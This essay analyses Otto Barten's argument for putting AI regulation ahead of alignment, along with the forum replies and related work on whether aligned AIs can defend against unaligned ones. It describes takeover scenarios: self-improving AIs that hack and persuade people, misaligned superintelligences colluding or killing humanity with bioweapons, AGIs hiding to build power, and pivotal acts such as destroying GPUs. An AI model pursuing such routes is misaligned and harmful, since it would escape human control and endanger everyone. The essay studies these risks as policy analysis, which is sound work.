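# Otto Barten's case for putting AI regulation before AI alignment

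## The August 2023 post and its argument

Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate. On 24 August 2023 he published *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Barten argued that making one powerful AI safe would not save humanity, because somebody else could still build an unsafe one. He concluded that people who want to prevent extinction should put regulation ahead of technical safety work. According to his LessWrong page, the post drew 65 points and 39 comments, more than any of his other posts there.

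Barten is a physicist and sustainable energy engineer by training. He founded the Existential Risk Observatory in May 2021 in the belief, set out in its introduction of itself, that most people had never heard of existential risk and that hardly anyone was working to tell them. In November 2024 he described its activities as media work, events, research and policy advice.

### The basic concepts

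An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The August post is about one such risk, AI takeover, in which an AI gains control of the world against human will. The AI in these scenarios is usually a superintelligence, one that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

A month before the post, Barten and Meindertsma (2023), in *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, described how an AI takeover might happen. An AI as capable as a person could do AI research and build a better AI, which could then build a better one still. If this loop produced a superintelligence, it would pursue whatever goal it had ended up with. It might hack computers across the internet, win people over with invented stories, or pay them to do what it needed. Barten and Meindertsma expect human extinction to come about as a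 side effect, much as humans have driven many species extinct while growing food and expanding their economies.

AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Barten and Meindertsma stress that alignment does not limit an AI's power or necessarily prevent a takeover. The labs accept that a superintelligence would act on its own, and they try to make it act on human values. People disagree about those values, and developers cannot yet ensure that a trained model pursues the right goal in conditions that differ from its training.

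The last term is the pivotal act. LessWrong's reference page defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and notes that by late 2021 researchers were using it for events that decisively secure a win or make one far more likely. Barten uses it more narrowly to mean deliberately using an early powerful AI to stop anyone from building a dangerous one, though some commenters objected to the way he and others used the term. The stock example is melting all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI. It goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) offered "burn all GPUs" as a rough measure of how much power such an act would take, and added that he would not recommend it.

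### From postponement to regulation first

Barten had made a similar argument in *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* (2020). He proposed that states hold back AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks) until alignment had made it safe enough, which might be "anywhere between soon and never". He listed five objections, three of them from the AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo: a call for postponement might turn AI researchers against the people working on safety; useful regulation would be very hard to pass; hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so AGI might arrive more abruptly; safety research might be a better use of the few people available; and a delay might bind only the most careful developers. Barten answered the last objection by saying that the delay should come through a global treaty, or at least one among the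 states most likely to build AGI, so that it affected all of them equally.

The TIME article of 20 July 2023, which Barten wrote with Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, was more concrete. They wanted governments to ban the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. Regulators would judge this by the amount of computation used in training, and would adjust the limit as algorithms became more efficient. The United States and Britain could act quickly because the leading labs were there. An international agreement that included China would have to follow, and later hardware regulation to prevent the use of new consumer chips for large-scale training. Work beyond the limit could resume only after someone had "decisively" solved technical alignment and other conditions were met.

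In both of these pieces, regulation is a temporary measure until alignment is ready. In the August post, Barten gives it a larger role, arguing that a lasting restriction would be enough by itself to prevent extinction, and that it would still be needed even if alignment succeeded.

### The argument

Barten's argument runs as follows.

1. Safe AIs do not stop other people from building dangerous ones. An oracle (an AI that only answers questions) or a satisficer (an AI that settles for a good-enough result) might be harmless. Sooner or later, though, someone will build an AI with an unbounded goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Barten quotes Yudkowsky's remark that anyone who just needs an object that does nothing dangerous "could try a sponge".
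2. Humanity is therefore safe only if nobody ever builds an unaligned superintelligence, or if something reliably stops such an AI once it exists.
3. Barten sees three ways to get there. An aligned superintelligence could perform a pivotal act. Governments could limit access to advanced AI and go on limiting it. Or aligned AIs could hold off unaligned ones indefinitely, which would require an offense-defense balance that favors the defender.
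4. The leading labs, governments and policy institutes do not seem to be planning a pivotal act. They talk about non-proliferation and regulation, to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

From this turn to regulation Barten draws four consequences:

5. Regulation remains necessary even after someone solves alignment. Plenty of actors would otherwise run a superintelligence without safety measures, on purpose or by mistake.
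6. Once such regulation exists, governments could also use it to shut out everyone, including the leading labs. That would be an AI pause.
7. If governments can shut out everyone and keep doing so, they have removed the existential risk, even if nobody ever solves alignment.
8. An aligned superintelligence that performs no pivotal act hardly changes the rules that governments need, because the rules must still bind everyone outside the handful of labs that count as safe.

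So in this scenario, people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation. Barten still sees legitimate reasons to pursue alignment, since an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and multiply wealth. But he would leave that work to industry, which would also have to prove that the resulting AIs are safe.

Barten describes the difficulty in the first two steps as "evolutionary" and credits Anthony Berglas and Dan Hendrycks with earlier accounts of it. There will be many builders over a very long time, and one bad AI is enough. Because the question is whether this ever happens, even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 1 percent chance that someone builds an unaligned superintelligence and it takes over. Humanity's chance of getting through a century is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, and its chance of getting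 through five centuries is below 1 percent. A well-behaved AI that does not interfere with other AI projects would not change the yearly risk. A pivotal act or a lasting restriction would push the risk toward zero by stopping anyone from building an unaligned superintelligence, while a successful defense would stop one from taking over after it was built.

Barten acknowledges that the three routes overlap. He describes a pivotal act as a very restrictive and illegal way of winning the contest between offense and defense. If a state carried it out, it would also resemble an extreme, illegal form of regulation. States might also use aligned AIs to enforce regulation on AI hardware, which would be close to a pivotal act but probably legal. Some kinds of regulation might improve the defender's odds. He expects further research to find more routes and hybrids.

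In the summary at the top of the post, Barten mentions only the pivotal act and regulation, and on that basis states flatly that aligning an AGI "would not reduce existential risk". He raises the third route, in which aligned AIs protect the world from unaligned ones, only after drawing this conclusion. If that route can work, step 5 and the headline claim both fail. His only arguments against it are that most people do not seem to find it realistic and that he expects offense to beat defense.

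That expectation is half of what he calls his personal bet. The other half is that regulation is more likely to succeed than the alignment route. For the alignment route to succeed, somebody has to solve alignment before a superintelligence capable of takeover exists, and the aligned AI then has to carry out a successful pivotal act. For regulation to succeed, countries have to coordinate and put good enough hardware or data rules in place. Barten's view is understandable, since the alignment route needs both parts to work and, according to step 4, nobody is working on the second. If solving alignment in time had even odds and a successful pivotal act after it had a one in ten chance, the combined probability would be 5 percent. But regulation also depends on several things going right, since governments have to agree, the rules have to be technically adequate, and they have to last. Barten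 doesn't estimate the probability of any of these. He does rely on growing public awareness, but in November 2024, fifteen months later, he put awareness of AI existential risk among Americans at only around 15 percent and named low awareness as a major reason why regulation failed to pass.

The route more likely to succeed may not be the one where an extra year of work does the most good, because many people may already be working on it or more work may barely improve its chances. Advising people to work on it therefore needs a further argument, which the August post omits but Barten had made in a comment under his 2020 post. He wrote that postponement was then more neglected than technical safety research and that most people could not contribute to technical research anyway, so an hour spent on postponement was probably worth more, except perhaps for a talented safety researcher. This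 is a reasonable case about where the next volunteer should go, but it depends on how crowded each field is at the time, which the August post does not discuss.

Barten's post is mostly about takeover, and he leaves open whether its argument holds for other existential risks from AI. It covers the "end game" and leaves out the intermediate states. He acknowledges that there may be routes other than these three. All three look difficult, and he finds their likelihoods hard to quantify, so he thinks betting on any of them could be worthwhile. He also reports that the experts he discussed the idea with were divided.

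### How strong the regulation has to be

Barten defines "AI Regulation" as any measure that can restrict "any actor's access to advanced AI for any period of time". The post's final sentence recommends work on a much more demanding kind of regulation, which could "globally and indefinitely limit access to advanced AI for all actors".

A measure that can limit "any" actor for "any" period could mean one that limits at least one actor for at least a while, or one that can limit whichever actor regulators choose for as long as they choose. Barten's argument relies on both meanings. When he observes that regulation has become the mainstream solution, he can only mean the first kind, because in 2023 no government was preparing to bar every lab in the world from developing advanced AI. But his conclusion in step 7, that regulation would remove the existential risk, requires the second kind. Support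 from governments and labs for the first kind is therefore little evidence about the chances of the second.

A clear case of the modest kind came on 12 June 2026, when the US government issued an export control directive against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two advanced models from the American developer Anthropic. The directive barred everyone who was not a US national, including foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended the models for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Two weeks after that, the government let Anthropic partially re-release Mythos 5, and by the end of June it had lifted the directive entirely. The government had issued the directive because of cybersecurity concerns, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models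 after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

This was a real limit on access to advanced AI. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, it was the first time a government had enforced export controls to govern access to an AI model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, saw the episode as the beginning of a de facto licensing system. It easily meets the modest reading of Barten's definition. But only one country imposed the limit, and it applied to two models from one company for less than three weeks. It also restricted who could use the models, whereas the danger in Barten's first step comes from who can build them. Lawfare also notes that Donald Trump, after returning to office, rescinded a Biden administration rule that had placed model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under export control. A limit that holds "indefinitely" has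 to survive changes of government in every country that matters.

Regulation also has to remain effective as technology improves. The year before Barten's post, Yudkowsky argued that weaker and weaker actors would become able to build a dangerous AI, because GPUs are widespread and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading actor could destroy the world, five others would be able to do the same. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this outcome unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. A fixed rule therefore protects less each year, and regulators have to keep tightening it. Barten discusses regulating hardware and data, which would not directly prevent someone from finding a more efficient algorithm but could make it harder to use one.

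A regime that has a 1 percent chance each year of collapsing, with a takeover to follow, has the same 37 percent chance of lasting a century. A pivotal act has a version of this problem, since Barten notes that the aligned AI might have to keep melting new hardware forever. Weaker regulation could still be well worth having because it provides time, but that time is only useful if somebody uses it, most obviously for alignment research. This leads back to Barten's 2020 position that postponement and alignment need each other, and away from ranking one above the other.

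### From almost everyone to everyone

Step 6 moves from regulation that stops almost everyone from building AGI to regulation that stops everyone. Barten defends this step in the comment thread. He writes that the labs themselves propose rules to keep nearly everyone else from building AGI, and that the regulation this requires is "almost exactly the same" as regulation that stops everyone.

Barten has a good case on inspection. Whether or not a ban exempts safe labs, somebody has to know where the advanced chips are and who is using large numbers of them. This has to be done worldwide, since a careless actor may turn up in any country. In some ways a ban without exceptions is simpler, because regulators would not need to decide which labs are safe, guard exempt labs' models against theft, or worry that those labs' discoveries will leak and help everyone else. The labs that would otherwise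 be exempt would also be the easiest to find. Barten and Meindertsma observed in July 2023 that only large AI companies and data centers could train the leading models.

The labs' support for a regime with exceptions is no evidence that they would accept one without them. Exceptions would leave the strongest companies, and the governments behind them, with an advantage over all their rivals. Removing the exceptions would take that advantage away from the parties whose cooperation the regime most needs, and would deny the public the benefits that exempt labs might have delivered. A commenter on Barten's 2020 post had already described the difficulty for governments, which would have to apply the rules to themselves while each believed the others were cheating. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for what step 7 requires, a regime with no exceptions, even for governments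 and militaries.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, and nearly every country has joined. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, relies on much the same inspections but exempts nobody, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. AI may turn out differently, because a government that believed its own superintelligence might kill its citizens would have a stronger selfish reason to give it up than a nuclear power has to disarm. Barten places his hope in rising public awareness, which amounts to hoping that governments will come to believe this. Until they do, excluding the last few states is likely to be much harder than excluding all the others, even if the inspections are similar.

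The yearly chance of an AI takeover has two parts, one from the labs that regulators would exempt and one from everyone else. Alignment work at the exempt labs reduces only the first part. If the second part stays above zero forever, disaster eventually comes whatever those labs achieve, and in that sense Barten is right that alignment alone does not save anyone. Regulation that exempts those labs reduces the second part but not the first, so only regulation without exceptions reduces both. If governments can restrain everyone but the strongest labs, human survival depends on whether those labs have aligned their AI, which is work Barten proposes to leave to industry.

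## Objections in the comment thread and Barten's replies

### Defense by growth

Barten's August post gave only a few lines to the possibility that aligned AIs could protect the world from unaligned ones. A commenter under *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* thought he was wrong to dismiss it. The commenter argued that an AI aligned well enough to do AI research and run industry and security forces could develop its technology to the limit and build an industrial base in space from unclaimed resources. Any later unaligned AI would then be hopelessly short of resources, even if it caught up technologically. In the commenter's scenario, no state would lose its sovereignty, though the expansion might breach the Outer Space Treaty unless governments revised it.

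The commenter considered the weapons that a small attacker might use against such a civilization. Physical barriers, detection and sterilization would stop engineered diseases. A very rich defender would probably find any software flaw that a poor attacker could find, and millions of drones and interceptors could counter each nuclear attack. If physics does allow one small actor to destroy everything, for example by triggering a collapse of the vacuum, the larger civilization would discover the method first and could ban it by treaty or, failing that, by force. The commenter concluded that a ban on AGI remains necessary after the first AGI only if alignment has failed.

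Barten said little about the engineering. He wrote that an aligned AI has to be aligned to people, and that people would be terrified by an alien industrial power growing in space, whatever the company behind it told them. They would want to restrain it, and an aligned AI would have to take that seriously. Even if experts favored the expansion, persuading the public could take a very long time. He also doubted the timing, since an AI might be able to take over the world before any AI could build a large industry in space.

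The doubt about timing is more serious. The commenter's argument works only if the gap in resources exists before anyone builds an unaligned AI capable of takeover. If takeover requires only hacking and persuasion, while creating the gap takes years of construction, something else has to protect the world in the meantime, and regulation is the obvious candidate. But this supports regulation only until the defenses are ready, which is much less than Barten asks for.

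The commenter replied that governments might not be able to wait for public consent, because explosive industrial growth could let one country safely disarm its nuclear rivals. Other countries would have to stop that growth or match it, either by making deals to hold back, if they could verify or trust them, or by expanding quickly themselves. Barten did not answer this argument. The argument weakens his claim that the public would hold the expansion back, but it hardly makes growth look safe, because a government racing to expand has little time to check whether its AI is aligned.

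The two also disagreed about what stands in the way of a ban. The commenter thought it was doubt about the size of the misalignment risk, so research demonstrating that risk might be the best tool for changing policy. In Barten's experience of the public debate, most people readily believed that an AI might not share their interests, but they could not believe that it would soon be powerful enough to take over. He therefore expected alignment research to do little to change policy. The commenter answered that AI would keep growing visibly more powerful, which would increase both the fear of disaster and the wish to get AI first. The commenter thought the wish to get AI first was outweighing the fear, judging by hearings in Congress and the rejection of that year's open letter calling for a pause.

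Barten may well have been right about the public in 2023, but AI progress by itself removes doubt about what AI can do. Once that doubt is gone, a government choosing between racing and stopping needs to know how likely its own AI is to turn against it, and alignment researchers study that question.

### Lock-in

Another commenter worried that using regulation to guarantee that nobody ever builds AGI would require a society far more stable than any state has ever been. If that society had bad rulers, it might never get rid of them. The commenter thought this could sacrifice most of the value of the future, unless the people enforcing the regulation were purely altruistic.

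Barten replied that he was not proposing to rule out AGI, since companies could build it once they had proved it safe. He repeated that governments would need nearly the same rules even with an aligned AGI. He was also more optimistic, expecting people to keep their democracies and freedom of expression while some industries and researchers lost the right to do certain things, as already happens under other regulation.

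The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that an authority able to physically prevent all unauthorized AI would have enormous power over everyone else, whether or not anybody had an aligned AGI. Democracies use checks and balances because they assume that officials will abuse power if they can, and the commenter could not see how those checks would survive centuries of the necessary surveillance. The commenter asked for an enforcement mechanism that nobody could also use to silence dissidents or enrich themselves, but Barten did not offer one.

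This objection challenges Barten's central argument. A tyranny that nobody can ever remove is a permanent loss of humanity's future, and so an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. If regulation prevents an AI takeover but creates a serious chance of such a tyranny, existential risk remains. The commenter conceded that survival might still require accepting the risk of tyranny, but wanted people to weigh the two risks openly.

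The size of the second risk depends heavily on hardware. If dangerous AI requires a large data center, inspectors can concentrate on chip factories and data centers, and most people will hardly notice, but inspectors will have to look into homes if a few consumer devices are enough. The commenter dr_s first compared the problem to nuclear proliferation in a world where anyone could make an "atomic pipe bomb" from rocks, then withdrew the comparison as too pessimistic, since nobody would be training AGI on a gaming laptop any time soon. dr_s hoped for rules that would stop the big labs from building AGI, leave specialized AI and lesser open-source software alone, and perhaps monitor large hoards of GPUs, but expected politicians to overreach.

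In a comment elsewhere on LessWrong, Barten said he thought a worldwide ban on hardware beyond 1990 levels, with confiscation of everything newer, would work if it had political support. He meant it as a lower bound, to show that robust regulation is possible, and called research into less damaging options long overdue. The ban also illustrates the commenter's worry, because regulators who have to keep tightening the rules would be moving toward it.

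Lock-in is a danger on the other routes as well. Barten has argued that if a programmer, a chief executive or a group of shareholders decided what a superintelligence did, they would no longer need the rest of humanity. So the objection shows that the design of the regulator needs as much thought as the ban, but not that regulation is worse than an aligned superintelligence. In a later discussion under the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, participants could name ways in which regulation might do net harm, such as governments being worse at alignment than companies, but one had seen little beyond cursory brainstorming on the subject.

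### Regulation that buys time

A third commenter called the choice between regulation and a pivotal act a false dichotomy. Most plans this commenter had heard of combine the two. Regulation delays dangerous projects while people develop AI technologies that each reduce the risk a little, by strengthening enforcement or improving the odds of defense. Eventually these add up to the equivalent of a pivotal act. This approach assumes that AI improves at least somewhat gradually. The commenter admitted that nobody had laid it out in much realistic detail, because most people in AI governance were busy with near-term rules.

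The commenter recommended the work of Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) describes the "deployment problem", in which a developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but one that moves too slowly may let a less careful one get ahead. Like Barten, Karnofsky thinks that solving alignment is not enough. He would be nervous even if a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers might skip the extra work. He hopes that at any given time the cautious developers and governments are together strong enough to contain the incautious ones.

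A second essay, Karnofsky's *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022), describes an imaginary company, Magma, that is about to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world, and an international agency that monitors such projects. Until Magma has powerful AI it can trust, it works on alignment and security and makes deals with competitors to slow the race, while the agency looks for dangerous projects. Once Magma has systems that are both powerful and safe, it deploys them widely. Because people trust these systems, they attract more resources, and Magma uses them to develop the next generation and keep careful actors ahead of careless ones. Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022) lists uses for such systems, including speeding up alignment research and helping governments detect violations of an agreement.

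If the careful side starts to lose its lead, the agency can ask governments to suppress dangerous AI projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. Even if everything goes well and misaligned AI is no longer a major worry, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* describes a risk that some people and governments will try to use advanced technology to seize power and lock in bad worlds.

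Barten did not reply to the comment about the false dichotomy. His post allows for hybrids of the three routes, but his conclusion still treats regulation and alignment as competing priorities. The two depend on each other in Karnofsky's sequence, as they did in Barten's own 2020 post. In that sequence, an aligned AI means strict regulation does not have to last forever. Without an aligned AI, Magma never gets past the first stage, and the world is left with Barten's indefinite ban.

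The sequence can fail at many points, though. The careful developers have to be ahead and recognize when their own systems are safe, and progress has to be slow enough for them to use one generation before the next arrives. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky still sees a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the research fields working on the problem hardly grow. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, which Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he put the chance of things going well at roughly 50 percent even if humanity stays reckless. He still thought humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as it could and taking far more risk than it should. By then he worked at Anthropic. He also rejected the common view that everyone in AI wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, a treaty that removes competitive pressure will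 not be enough to slow the developers who want to go fast anyway, which is a problem for both temporary and permanent regulation.

### The meaning of a pivotal act

dr_s called the idea of a pivotal act "borderline insanity" and wrote an imaginary conversation to make the point, in which a lab explains that its AGI will do something drastic to stop all dangerous AGIs, but that nobody knows what. No politician would endorse such a plan, and it would require a nearly infallible superintelligence, which dr_s doubted was possible.

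A commenter named Oliver replied that this was a bad misunderstanding. He said Yudkowsky talked about pivotal acts to make people be clear about how they would use an early AGI to end the period of danger, and was arguing against plans that leave this decision to the AI. Oliver wrote that the whole point of a minimal pivotal act is that the developer does not need to have aligned the AI completely. Another commenter added that supporters often look for acts that need only a narrow superintelligence, such as one that designs nanotechnology, and that Barten had used the term in a somewhat non-standard way. *AGI Ruin* supports both commenters, since Yudkowsky makes clear there that he isn't asking for total alignment with exact human values and that he has in mind an AI that carries out some pivotal feat of engineering.

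The correction matters for Barten's bet because he assumed the route requires an aligned superintelligence. If a limited system is enough, the alignment step becomes easier. dr_s answered that people would then have to work out the details of the act themselves, which would probably be horribly complicated. So some of the difficulty moves from alignment to planning, and it is hard to tell how much remains.

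dr_s's political argument survives the correction. Whether anyone may build AGI is a question about restricting human freedom, and people can settle it by majority consent and enforcement or by a minority's overwhelming force. A pivotal act is the second option, and dr_s thought that its supporters were trying to turn a political problem into a technical one. Melting another country's GPUs would also damage its military hardware, which is sabotage at the least and possibly an act of war. If labs took up the idea, each would fear that a rival would get there first and not stop at the GPUs. If the whole world agreed to the act, it would simply be regulation. The commenter who had defended the term broadly accepted this description but expected less of a race, with most of the important players cooperating against a minority who wanted to build AGI as fast as possible.

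Barten did not disagree with dr_s's verdict. He answered that anyone who dismisses pivotal acts should offer a plan more likely to stop everyone from ever building an unaligned superintelligence, and that his own plan was regulation. That demand is reasonable, and it also applies to critics of regulation. Another comment casts doubt on Barten's inference from the labs' silence that they have no pivotal act in mind. An organization planning one would be unlikely to say so in public, since the public and every government would object.

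Some people would pursue the same goal without relying on a single act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many people and institutions change humanity's course together. Critch accepts that this requires more coordination, but expects it to involve less extreme risk-taking. According to a commenter's summary of the dispute, Yudkowsky doubts that any such process could work while remaining politically acceptable, and did not accept Critch's "AI immune system" as an example. In practice, Critch's proposal would look a lot like Karnofsky's and raise the same question of whether many modest measures are enough.

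### Detection and persuasion

Barten also posted his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. In the comments, the user rileyharris questioned the unqualified claim that aligning an AGI would not reduce existential risk. The commenter argued that an aligned AGI could help detect and prevent other power-seeking AGIs, which would make the world much safer without removing the danger completely.

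Barten replied that preventing people from building AI would usually be against their will, and that only a state could do it legally. He therefore saw the suggestion as regulation aided by aligned AI. He called this realistic and agreed that it "may reduce existential risk somewhat", but thought getting any regulation in place was more urgent than a far-fetched way to enforce it better.

With that, Barten gave up the literal claim in his summary. How much he gave up depends on how well the detection works. In the earlier illustration, a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe gave humanity about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. If AI-aided inspectors caught half of the dangerous projects, the yearly chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.5 percent, and the chance of surviving a century would rise to about 61 percent. The chance of surviving five centuries would still be only about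 8 percent. rileyharris is right that this is a lot safer, but the problem remains unsolved, as Barten says.

One LessWrong commenter suggested that an aligned superintelligence could, given enough time, work out what needs doing and persuade people to do it, so nobody would have to ask it for anything drastic. The same commenter acknowledged that people might ignore the advice, knowing that a superintelligence would persuade them whether or not it was aligned. To trust it, they would need evidence of its alignment that doesn't come from the AI itself, which again requires technical research. Another reply objected that all these proposals start with an already superintelligent AI, while defending the world probably takes more intelligence than wrecking it.

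### An illustrative calculation

The figures here are invented, and serve only to show which of the disagreements matter most for Barten's bet.

Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that researchers solve alignment before anyone builds an AI capable of takeover. If they do, there is a 0.05 chance that the aligned AI carries out a successful pivotal act and, independently, a 0.1 chance that aligned AIs can defend the world without one. Both fail with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, so the alignment route works with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.855), or about 0.06. If lasting regulation has a 0.15 chance of working, it is more than twice as likely to succeed as alignment, and Barten's ranking is correct.

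If defense instead holds with probability 0.7 and the other estimates stay the same, the alignment route works with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.3), or about 0.29, nearly twice the figure for regulation. Alignment ranks above regulation once the chance that defense holds exceeds about 0.34. Removing pivotal acts would lower the two totals for the alignment route only slightly, to 0.04 and 0.28, so the long argument about what Yudkowsky meant matters much less to Barten's conclusion than the few comments about defense.

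The danger of lock-in lowers the threshold that defense must meet to change the ranking. If a third of the regimes that kept AGI away for good turned into permanent tyrannies, regulation would have only a 0.10 chance of a good outcome, and the threshold would be about 0.21.

Regulation could also help the alignment route instead of competing with it. If temporary regulation gave researchers enough time to raise their chance of solving alignment first from 0.4 to 0.6, that route's chance of success would rise from 0.06 to 0.09 if aligned AI is weak at defense, and from 0.29 to 0.43 if it is strong. The gain is about five times as large in the second case.

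## Can aligned AI hold off unaligned AI?

Barten's case for putting regulation before alignment depends largely on whether aligned AIs could protect the world from unaligned ones. In the two years after the August 2023 post, he and several others studied this question more closely, and he became less sure of the answer.

### A world of many AIs

In February 2024 Barten argued on LessWrong that a popular picture of AI catastrophe, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, was very unlikely to end in extinction. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways things could go wrong without a single AI suddenly seizing power. In one, AI makes people ever better at getting what they can measure, which causes a slow catastrophe. In the other, training produces AIs that try to expand their own influence, until they dominate a system and it suddenly breaks down.

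Barten put the chance of an existential catastrophe from both together at under 0.1 percent. He assumed that no AI in such a world could take over alone, each would run only a small part of it, their goals would differ, and companies would introduce them years apart. If an AI chief executive harmed the public, an AI journalist would have a great story and an AI policymaker would write new rules. He thought ordinary rules on AI use, like the EU's AI Act, could correct mistakes as they appeared.

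Some commenters disagreed strongly. One pointed out that humans have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without a master plan, and another expected AIs to be at least as good as people at making deals with one another. Barten still thought extinction unlikely on this path, but became less confident about giving an upper bound.

In this argument he relies on AIs to keep each other in check, which he doubted in 2023, but these AIs are too weak to take over. For AI strong enough to take over, he still thought the world needed either a pause, or alignment together with a pivotal act or a favorable offense-defense balance.

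Seth Herd, who works on alignment, has a similar worry about a scenario with no unaligned AI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) expects developers to build AGIs that follow human orders, partly because the people in charge of AI projects like power. Unless somebody carries out a pivotal act, more and more people will then control an AGI that can improve itself. Herd compares their position to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if all held back, but whoever attacks first probably wins. An owner could tell an AGI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, and keep improving itself until it had a winning strategy. Decent people would hesitate to give that order, so the worst person in the group may well give it first.

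A commenter noticed that Herd expects a pivotal act to be difficult but the first attack to succeed, even though an attacker who wins and then stops all rivals has performed a pivotal act. Herd replied that such an act could be feasible but so bloody that responsible people put it off. After the discussion, he thought humanity could survive a handful of AGIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hoped that the first groups to have AGI would declare a worldwide moratorium and use their AGIs to enforce it. That would be regulation in Barten's sense, but someone would have to solve alignment first.

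Michael Nielsen, a physicist who questioned alignment as a goal in a 2025 essay, imagined a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligence for an airborne virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. An AI that reliably does what its user intends would not protect people from a user like this.

### Outmatching the attacker

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence if aligned ones heavily outmatch it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) argues that the damage an agent can do depends on its relative power. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor pariah state.

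Barak treats intelligence, as a first approximation, as a resource produced by computing power. Some goes to attackers, some to defenders, and the rest to ordinary business. Better AI makes both attack and defense more effective, so the present order can survive as long as defenders keep a large enough advantage. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to grow faster than its size, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. If aligned AIs dominate, they should also discover any dangerous new technology first and have time to prepare.

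How large an advantage aligned AI needs depends on how much defense it takes to stop an attack. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, Barak thought 5,000 biology experts would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much damage as possible. Another participant thought it might take more than 5,000 to keep deaths below 30 percent if the 50 made mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. If unaligned AIs had 1 percent of the world's computing power and aligned defenders had the rest, the defenders would win easily if it took 10 units of defense to stop one unit of attack, but lose if it took 200. They would also need a good enough ratio for every dangerous technology, and several of these might arrive within a few years.

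Barak's argument therefore depends on someone keeping computing power away from hostile or careless users. Restricting advanced chips is an obvious way to do that, so his approach may require some of the regulation Barten wants.

### Six months behind

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers much of the planet with factories and, in mid-2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario makes this far too easy for the AI. He objects that the attacker gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the scenario also has cures for cancer and aging by 2029.

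Buterin proposes defenses against each weapon. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together that is a factor of 18, and he thinks a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop even measles. Constant genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment would make it hard for a new disease to spread unnoticed. In cybersecurity, he expects defense to win eventually, because developers with excellent AI bug-finders can remove the flaws before releasing their code. Against a superhuman persuader, people would have their own loyal, slightly weaker AI to analyze what they hear. These defenses do not have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position may not risk an attack that is likely to fail even partly.

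He names three conditions for all this: the leading AI must not control every local security force, be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, or dominate the information people receive.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that the world would meet them. He agrees that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular attack, but he expects the leading companies to absorb or squash their rivals, leaving only misaligned AIs able to build the defenses. Even if an aligned rival survived, he fears that a six-month lag would be too much, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to delay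 a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because it takes years to build large amounts of physical infrastructure. Lukas Finnveden worried that several misaligned superintelligences would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson answered that one of them might prefer to make a deal with people and inform on the others. Yudkowsky doubted that defenses would arrive in time. He asked why, if defensive AI always stays ahead, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

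Davidson's point is strong only if a takeover needs factories and robot armies rather than just hacking and persuasion. A six-month gap also matters more when AI is improving itself quickly, because it then produces a larger difference in ability.

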